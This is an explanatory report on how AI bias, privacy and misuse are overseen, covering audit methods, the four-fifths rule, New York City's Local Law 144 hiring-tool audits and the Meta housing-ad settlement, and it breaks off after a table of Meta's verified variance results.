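# Oversight of AI bias, privacy violations and misuse: how audits, impact assessments and monitoring are designed, enforced and perform

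## The three risks and the tools used against them

Overseeing an AI system means finding out whether it harms people and holding someone responsible when it does. Governments, courts and companies have a fairly small set of tools for this: audits, impact assessments, monitoring, incident reports and public registers, backed by fines, orders and lawsuits. Much of the effort goes into the three risks of bias, privacy violations and misuse.

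An AI system is biased when it puts members of a particular race, sex, age band or other group at an unjustified disadvantage. A common example is hiring, where an employer has software score résumés and a person reads only those near the top. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that such screens can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain, and that the data behind them does not sufficiently reflect all workers. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

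Violating privacy means collecting, using or revealing personal information without a right to do so. Developers copy text and images from the web in bulk to train AI models, so a résumé posted online for employers may become training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports an audit of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with their captions. The auditors found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. They also estimated that the tool the collection's makers used to blur faces missed at least 100 million real faces.

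Misuse is a user's deliberate use of a system to hurt someone or break the law. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot to write a convincing text message that appears to come from a parcel service and includes a link for paying a small customs fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intentional misuse from cases where a system misbehaves without ill will from the user, such as by giving unreliable answers or pursuing the wrong goal.

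No single check catches all three risks, because the evidence for each is in a different place. A rejected applicant cannot tell from one rejection whether the software is biased. Someone has to compare many decisions across groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Privacy harm often leaves no trace in a system's output because it happened when somebody took the data, so a checker needs records of where the data came from and the legal ground for taking it. Misuse cannot be identified from the model and its data alone, because the fake parcel message can match a genuine one word for word and differ only in who sends it and why. Somebody has to monitor what users do after release, which also involves collecting personal information.

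### Measuring bias

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. Group A has 400 qualified applicants and group B has 250. In both groups, a screening tool advances 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 250 |
| Qualified and advanced (80%) | 320 | 200 |
| Unqualified and advanced (10%) | 60 | 75 |
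| Total advanced | 380 | 275 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 27.5% |
| Share of those advanced who are qualified | 84% | 73% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 27.5 / 38 = 0.72. The tool therefore fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

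The tool passes a different test, which compares error rates. Its false positive rate, the share of people who should not be flagged but are, is 10% for both groups. Being flagged helps a job applicant, but in a fraud check it starts an investigation. The tool also misses 20% of qualified people in each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the standard names for the two tests. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, and equalized odds requires equal error rates.

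The same conflict can arise with other numbers. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the tool advances, and *f* the false positive rate. The selection rate is then *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*), or *f* + (*t* − *f*)*q*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the selection rates can match only when *q* is also the same, or when *t* equals *f*, meaning the tool cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones. To bring group B up to a ratio of 0.8, the employer would have to advance 29 more of its members. If all 29 are unqualified, group B's false positive rate rises to about 14%. If all 29 are qualified, the share of its qualified people who advance rises to about 92%, against 80% in group A. Either way, the two groups' error rates are no longer equal.

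Which measure deserves more weight depends largely on the figures 400 and 250. Equal error rates are reassuring only if the "qualified" label is accurate. If the label comes from old supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors were unfair to group B, the tool can reproduce their unfairness and still have equal error rates. The impact ratio needs no such label, so it is easy to compute, but it does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

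US employment law deals with this in two steps. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from the EEOC's 1978 hiring guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below 0.8 shifts attention to the employer but does not settle the case. The employer can then justify the procedure with a validation study showing that the results predict or reflect performance in the job. The underlying legal idea is disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful whether or not anyone intended it.

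The guidelines also allow exceptions to the 0.8 line. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. For example, if an employer advances 5 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 8 from another, the ratio is 0.75, but advancing one more person from the second group would raise it to 1.0. Ferrara argues that comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the gap is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

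A tool can also pass a test of outcomes and still treat people differently. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel out in the totals, so anyone who looks only at selection rates will miss them.

### Tools for finding problems

An audit examines a system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares audits to US car regulation, in which regulators test vehicles against safety and emissions standards and check manufacturers' fuel economy claims. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds that auditors must be independent of the team that built the system and that the purpose must be to hold someone to account.

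Who does the audit matters at least as much as the method. In an internal audit, the company's own staff examine the system. They can see nearly everything, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders do not regard such audits as credible and that companies rarely share the results. In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outside firm. In an independent audit, the auditor has no contract with the company and may be a regulator, a journalist, a university group or a charity. Researchers use the terms "internal" and "external" inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues call a hired firm "internal" because it has a contract with the company, while Cen and Alur call the same firm "external", so readers need to know who paid for an "external audit" to interpret claims about it.

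Most third-party algorithmic audits are commissioned, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), and payment is the weak point of such audits. The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment with environmental auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The researchers then changed the market so that auditors had a reason to report accurately. Reports became more truthful, far fewer plants were falsely reported as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution. In AI audits, there is often no agreed limit and no physical quantity to remeasure,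 which probably makes a falsely favorable report easier to write and harder to detect.

Independent auditors have the opposite problem. Birhane and colleagues describe them as free to choose their targets but having limited access and being exposed to retaliation from the companies they criticise. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) therefore argues that demanding audits is not enough and that policy must also allow third parties to take part. Government auditors can fill part of the gap. For public agencies, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends internal audit units but calls them insufficient, since they may share the blind spots of the teams they review. It would add oversight by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body.

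Cen and Alur say any auditor needs at least black-box access, which lets the auditor send the system inputs of their own choosing and record the outputs without seeing the inner workings. This works well for bias audits, because an auditor can submit thousands of résumés and compare the results. It is poorly suited to privacy audits, because no series of questions will reliably show how a developer obtained its data. Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests cannot establish whether developers followed good practice.

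Companies and auditors increasingly use AI models to do the checking, which raises a newer, technical concern about independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* examines whether the two sides share components that would fail together. Suppose the company's check and the auditor's check each miss a given fault 10% of the time. Both miss it 1% of the time if their misses are unrelated, but 5.5% of the time if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, which makes the second check much less useful than it appears.

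An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it, normally completed before anyone uses the system. The best-known legal form is the data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to Cen and Alur's summary, an organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, the risks to people's rights, and the measures against those risks, before high-risk processing begins and again when the risk changes. This is the only tool that can stop a bad data collection before it happens. But the organisation usually writes the assessment itself, and the assessment is a forecast, which can be wrong. The employer in the example above could estimate an impact ratio from last year's applicants that does not hold for this year's.

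Monitoring is the repeated measurement of a deployed system or of how people use it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers update models and users change their habits. They propose combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks of the system's behaviour. Monitoring is the main tool against misuse, because the harmful act does not exist until a user commits it.

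Incident reporting and public registers both depend on organisations to disclose facts that may embarrass them. An incident report is sent to an authority or a shared database when a system has caused harm or nearly did. A register lists the systems in use, with their purpose and owner. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires an entry in an EU database for high-risk systems, which face stricter duties because of what they are used for. A register doesn't find faults by itself, but it lets outsiders know that there is a system to examine. People scored by a hidden system often don't know this.

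### Means of enforcement

Cen and Alur list the GDPR's maximum fine as the higher of €10 million or 2% of annual worldwide turnover, doubled to €20 million or 4% for severe violations. The percentage is there for the largest firms. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million for a severe violation.

A fine doesn't shut down a system or delete data, so an authority or court may order a company to stop using a system, delete data, or delete a model that it trained on that data. Deleting the model is the most far-reaching of these orders. The reason for it is that removing a collection like CommonPool does not remove what other developers' models have already learned from it.

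Court supervision usually begins with a consent order, a binding settlement reached without a trial, in which a company accepts duties and typically outside checks. The court can enforce these duties for years, which makes this the enforcement tool most like monitoring.

Private lawsuits let the people affected act when no authority does. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the plaintiff in a US disparate impact case must show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

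These suits matter more now that federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact enforcement. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. It said employers need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The EEOC's agenda set November 2026 for a final rule rescinding the interpretive part of the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has also abandoned disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The statute remains in force, and National Law Review stresses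 that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it, while employers lose the official method for proving their defence.

### Four questions about any duty

A legal duty to audit, assess or monitor can fail at several points, and four questions locate the failure.

1. **Whom does the duty cover?** The developer builds or sells a system and the deployer uses it on people. With a hiring tool, the vendor knows the software and the employer holds the applicants' data, so a duty on only one of them may leave the other's half unexamined. Narrow definitions can also let most systems out.
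2. **Is it carried out?** Writing about audits runs well ahead of auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together: over 66% were concepts or proposals, and more than half named no explicit role for an auditor.
3. **Does it find the problem?** A clean report can mean a clean system, a weak test or a compliant auditor. Telling these apart takes a second source of truth, which the Gujarat researchers had in the plants' actual emissions and which AI oversight often lacks.
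4. **Does anything change?** Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and looked at audits by journalists, law firms, regulators and others as well. Only a subset led to results such as a fine, a redesign or a ban. Among the successes were legal campaigns by Foxglove, a British non-profit, which ended the Home Office's use of an algorithm for sorting visa applications. Academic audits tended to bring visible change when they named the company in public and the press, activists or regulators took up the findings.

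## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The law requires employers to publish figures on how their software treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but lets them keep using the software whatever the figures are. The idea was that job seekers would use the figures to decide where to apply, and that employers and vendors would improve their tools to protect their reputations.

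### What an employer must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for a job or a promotion. The law covers early screening as well as the final choice. DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes searches of a résumé bank for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

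An employer that uses such a tool for a job based in the city has four duties:

1. Before using the tool, and every year after that, it must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias.
2. It must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, along with the date it began using the tool.
3. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.
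4. It must disclose what data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, either on its website or within 30 days of a written request.

The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The vendor has no duties under the law. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a large seller of hiring software, raises the question of whether ordinary discrimination law applies directly to vendors.

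The city's 2023 rules, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces, set out the calculations. If the tool picks people to advance, the auditor computes each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor computes each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by racial and ethnic category, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The summary must also give the number of applicants whose group is unknown. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

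The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. At one violation a day, fines for a year of unlawful use would total at most $547,500. The law does not specify whether the city should count violations by tool, job posting or applicant, so the total could be much higher.

Local Law 144 sets no fine for a bad audit result. DCWP told employers that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has therefore complied with the law, while one that skips the audit has violated it even if its tool treats all groups equally.

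### Who decides whether a tool counts

Which tools the law covers depends mostly on the words "substantially assist". Under the 2023 rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives experience and a writing test 30% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. The second gives the score and experience 50% each. On a literal reading, it needs no audit because neither criterion outweighs the other, even though the score matters more there than at the first company. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement about the weighting.

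The "substantially assist" test was controversial from the start. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, most of them in auditing. Civil society groups, which included some of the researchers, had asked the city to drop the test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law came about said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition.

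### Why a missing audit proves nothing

A few months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues tried to measure compliance from the outside in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

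| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Some of these employers are violating the law and others are not, but nobody outside the companies can tell which, so the study does not show that about 95% of them broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be hiding it, or have posted it somewhere the students didn't look. A missing notice may have gone out by email, which the students could not see because they never submitted an application.

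Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The term describes what the public knows, so an employer in this position may be fully compliant or in open violation. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audit reports that the students had missed.

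The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it probably provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. But it does help show whether applicants can use the law as its drafters intended. The students often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports were. One employer published an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

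Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers may be withholding unfavorable audits. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

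It can be rational for an employer to withhold a bad audit, because plaintiffs can use the published figures as evidence and a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fine. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since retreated from disparate impact cases, which reduces the risk of a federal case, but private plaintiffs can still use the figures. Under the law, the employers whose figures the public most needs to see therefore have the strongest incentive not to publish them.

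### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. Two of its six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on hiring discrimination, but the researchers published their data and code so that others can check the analysis. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so they searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and job as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

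In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure counts audits, whereas the other study's nine out of 386 counts individual ratios. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and their 14 combinations, which makes 23 ratios. Three of these are 1 by definition, because the best-performing group in each set is compared with itself. If each of the other 20 had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 46% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. One low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, particularly if it comes from a small group.

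All of the low ratios came from comparing applicants by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for a group of White applicants. The remaining sets showed no clear trend.

Readers often cannot tell whether these figures describe the employer that published them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed data or has never used the tool before. An employer whose own results are heavily skewed could therefore contribute a small share of the data and publish an average that shows little bias. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers' reports, all by the auditor DCI Consulting Group, with apparently identical results for the same tools. Pooling is a plausible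 and lawful explanation, but readers could not tell from the reports whether the data had been pooled.

Auditors may also use artificial test data when they have too little real data. About 16% of the reports used it, and DCWP set no standards for how to make it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results would have been about the same however biased the tool was. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

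Even with good data, measuring a scoring tool at the median can miss disparities at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, and 55 from group A and 45 from group B score above the median. The impact ratio is 45 / 55 = 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are from group A and 6 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 6 / 14 = 0.43. The audit does not have to report that figure. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores and describing in detail the cutoffs employers use.

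### Missing demographic data

The most common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that some applicants had no recorded race or sex. The required calculations leave out these applicants, who far outnumbered those with complete records in several audits.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Let *n* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *s* the number of those whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants could belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between these bounds:

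*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower bound is a group's selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper bound is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

If a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.5, the published impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. But suppose another 100 applicants have no recorded group. If they all belong to this group, its selection rate could be as low as 40 / 200 = 0.2, if none of them were selected, or as high as 140 / 200 = 0.7, if all of them were. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. A ratio above 1 would mean that this group had a higher selection rate than the group that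 appeared to be ahead.

With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The data cannot rule this out, but the figure is not an estimate of how many tools are biased. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. They doubt that assumption too, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

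Employers could narrow the range with little effort, because the tool's records show how many applicants of unknown race it selected. Suppose it selected 45 of the 100 in the example. The worst case for the group is that all 55 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the selected ones do, which gives a selection rate of 40 / 155 and a ratio of 0.52. The best case is the reverse, which gives a rate of 85 / 145 and a ratio of 1.17. The range is still wide, but about a third narrower than before. The law does not require auditors to publish how many applicants of unknown race were selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws do so.

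DCWP does not allow auditors to guess missing demographic data, for example by inferring race or sex from names. Groves and colleagues heard that some do it anyway. In one case, a client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the US population is.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

The rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and DCWP does not approve auditors. Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had worked with their clients before. Some companies did early audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough.

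An auditor could please a client without falsifying anything. One interviewee explained that the guidance includes almost nothing on sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that give excellent results. The interviewee said they would never do this. No study seems to have rerun New York's tools on the full data to check whether auditors do.

The closest good evidence is an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with environmental auditors in Gujarat. State rules already required certain factories to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under a different system, which assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also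 earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

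The effect may not be the same size in New York. The reforms were introduced together, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the repeat measurements or the bonus. Gujarat also had a legal limit and a regulator that could punish factories that exceeded it. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, which reduces the reward for a false report, although the four-fifths rule gives employers an informal target.

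Gujarat's auditors reported to the regulator, whereas a New York employer receives the audit first and can decline to post it. The public record can therefore be skewed even if every auditor is honest. Random assignment and central payment would not fix this unless auditors also had to file their reports with the city.

The repeat measurements would transfer most easily. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who both work for the auditing firm Eticas, propose something similar in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They point out that auditors depend on data the client supplies. They want regulators to pick a small random share of audited systems and run them again with the developers and auditors, to check that the data matches the system in use. Outside supervision may also make it less of a problem that the company pays the auditor, as with the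 reviewer Meta pays to check its housing advertisements under a court settlement.

### Enforcement by the city

DCWP has relied mostly on complaints, which are a poor way to enforce this law. The agency asks complainants for the tool's name and type, but applicants normally learn that a tool exists from the employer's notice. Employers that ignore the law completely are therefore the hardest to report.

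In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that this was nine of 12 calls and that there were two real complaints in the two years. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

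The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already examined. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Researchers had identified these companies because they had published something, so reviewing them could not reveal employers that had published nothing.

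DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Null compliance makes the first claim hard to accept or refute, since the agency had done little to find out which employers the law covers. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

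Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, the auditor behind the identical results, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers. Both firms stand to gain business if employers expect tougher enforcement, so their forecasts of it deserve less weight than their accounts of the Comptroller's findings, which agree.

DCWP has since changed its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement, with more money and staff, under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The results so far are in areas other than hiring tools. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* reports a judgment against an employment agency over prohibited placement fees, with more than $2.2 million in civil penalties, and a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms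 over workers' pay. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by November 2026.

Stronger enforcement would probably produce more and better audits. It would not by itself make employers replace biased tools, because DCWP can penalise only a missing or defective audit, summary or notice, and it refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated decision tools affect employees.

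## Meta's housing advertisements under court supervision

New York City requires employers to publish their figures but not to improve them. A 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went further by requiring Meta to change how it delivers housing ads, meet numerical targets, and let an outside reviewer check the results every four months. A federal court supervised the settlement until June 27, 2026. The reviewer found that Meta met its targets. Independent researchers confirmed that bias, as the settlement measured it, had fallen, but also found that ads reached fewer people for the same money.

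### How the case arose

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as adults in one city. Meta's software then selects which of those people see the ad. In August 2018 a senior official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint alleging that both steps violated the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in housing ads. HUD issued a formal charge in March 2019, and Meta chose to have a federal court decide it. The two sides postponed the lawsuit to negotiate, and the Justice Department filed it with the finished settlement on June 21, 2022, so no court ruled on whether Meta had discriminated. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that Meta denies all wrongdoing.

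According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the federal government's first case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude users by protected traits such as race and religion. It also alleged that Meta used those traits in a "lookalike" tool, which found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and in delivery software that helped decide who in the target audience saw an ad. The department claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

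Meta could deal with targeting and lookalikes by removing features. It had already restricted the targeting options for housing ads under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and the new settlement made it stop using its revised lookalike tool for those ads. Delivery is harder to fix because there is no single feature to switch off. Meta acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or ZIP code. If women click on ads for apartments near schools more often than men do, software that selects viewers by how likely they are to click will show those ads more often to women.

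The settlement therefore required Meta to build a new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time but a trivial sum for a company of its size. The deadline for agreeing on numerical targets probably put more pressure on Meta. Without an agreement, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 and the government could have resumed litigation. The two sides agreed in January 2023, after a short extension.

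### Measuring the gap between two audiences

The targets compare an ad's actual audience with its eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. An impression is one display of an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the formulas:

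eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to the group's eligible users in the past 30 days / impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users in that time

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group / all impressions of this ad

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the sum runs over four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

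The eligible ratio gives more weight to heavy users. If 100 men each saw 200 ads last month and 100 women each saw 300, the women's eligible ratio is 30,000 / 50,000 = 0.6. An ad that delivers 60% of its impressions to women then has zero variance, although half of the eligible people are men. This weighting is defensible because Meta can only show ads to people while they are using its platforms, but it builds differences in usage into the definition of a fair audience.

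A variance of 10% can also hide a large relative gap. In the example with men and women, men receive 0.8 times their eligible share and women 1.2 times theirs, a ratio of 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The problem is worse for small groups. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 0.1, an ad that no Black user sees can have a variance of only 10%.

### How Meta changes who sees an ad

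Whenever Meta has a chance to show a user an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Advertisers generally set a budget and leave the bidding to Meta. The ads compete on this score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. This prediction can introduce differences between groups even if every advertiser targets everyone equally.

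The VRS multiplies the bid. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, an estimated action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.05, for a total value of 0.25. It loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.28. If the VRS raises the bid by 20%, the housing ad's total value becomes 0.29 and it wins.

Once an ad is running, the system periodically measures the ad's variance, and a machine learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid for a given viewer. The model receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's race or sex, and predicts which adjustment is most likely to reduce the variance. Advertisers don't learn what adjustments Meta made or what they cost.

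Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG uses a person's surname and ZIP code to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability is above 50%. A higher threshold would make the assignments more accurate but leave more people unassigned.

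New York forbids its auditors from inferring race this way. The settlement allows this inference, which avoids most of the missing data that undermines New York's audits but introduces errors in people's recorded race. Imana and colleagues warn that ignoring these errors can lead an auditor to underestimate disparities.

### The targets and the verified results

The targets apply to coverage, the share of housing ads in a four-month period whose variance stays within a limit. There are two limits, 10% and 5%, and separate targets for ads with at least 300 impressions and for those with more than 1,000. The table shows the results for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as the reviewer.

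| Limit on variance | Required, 300+ impressions | Achieved | Required, over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
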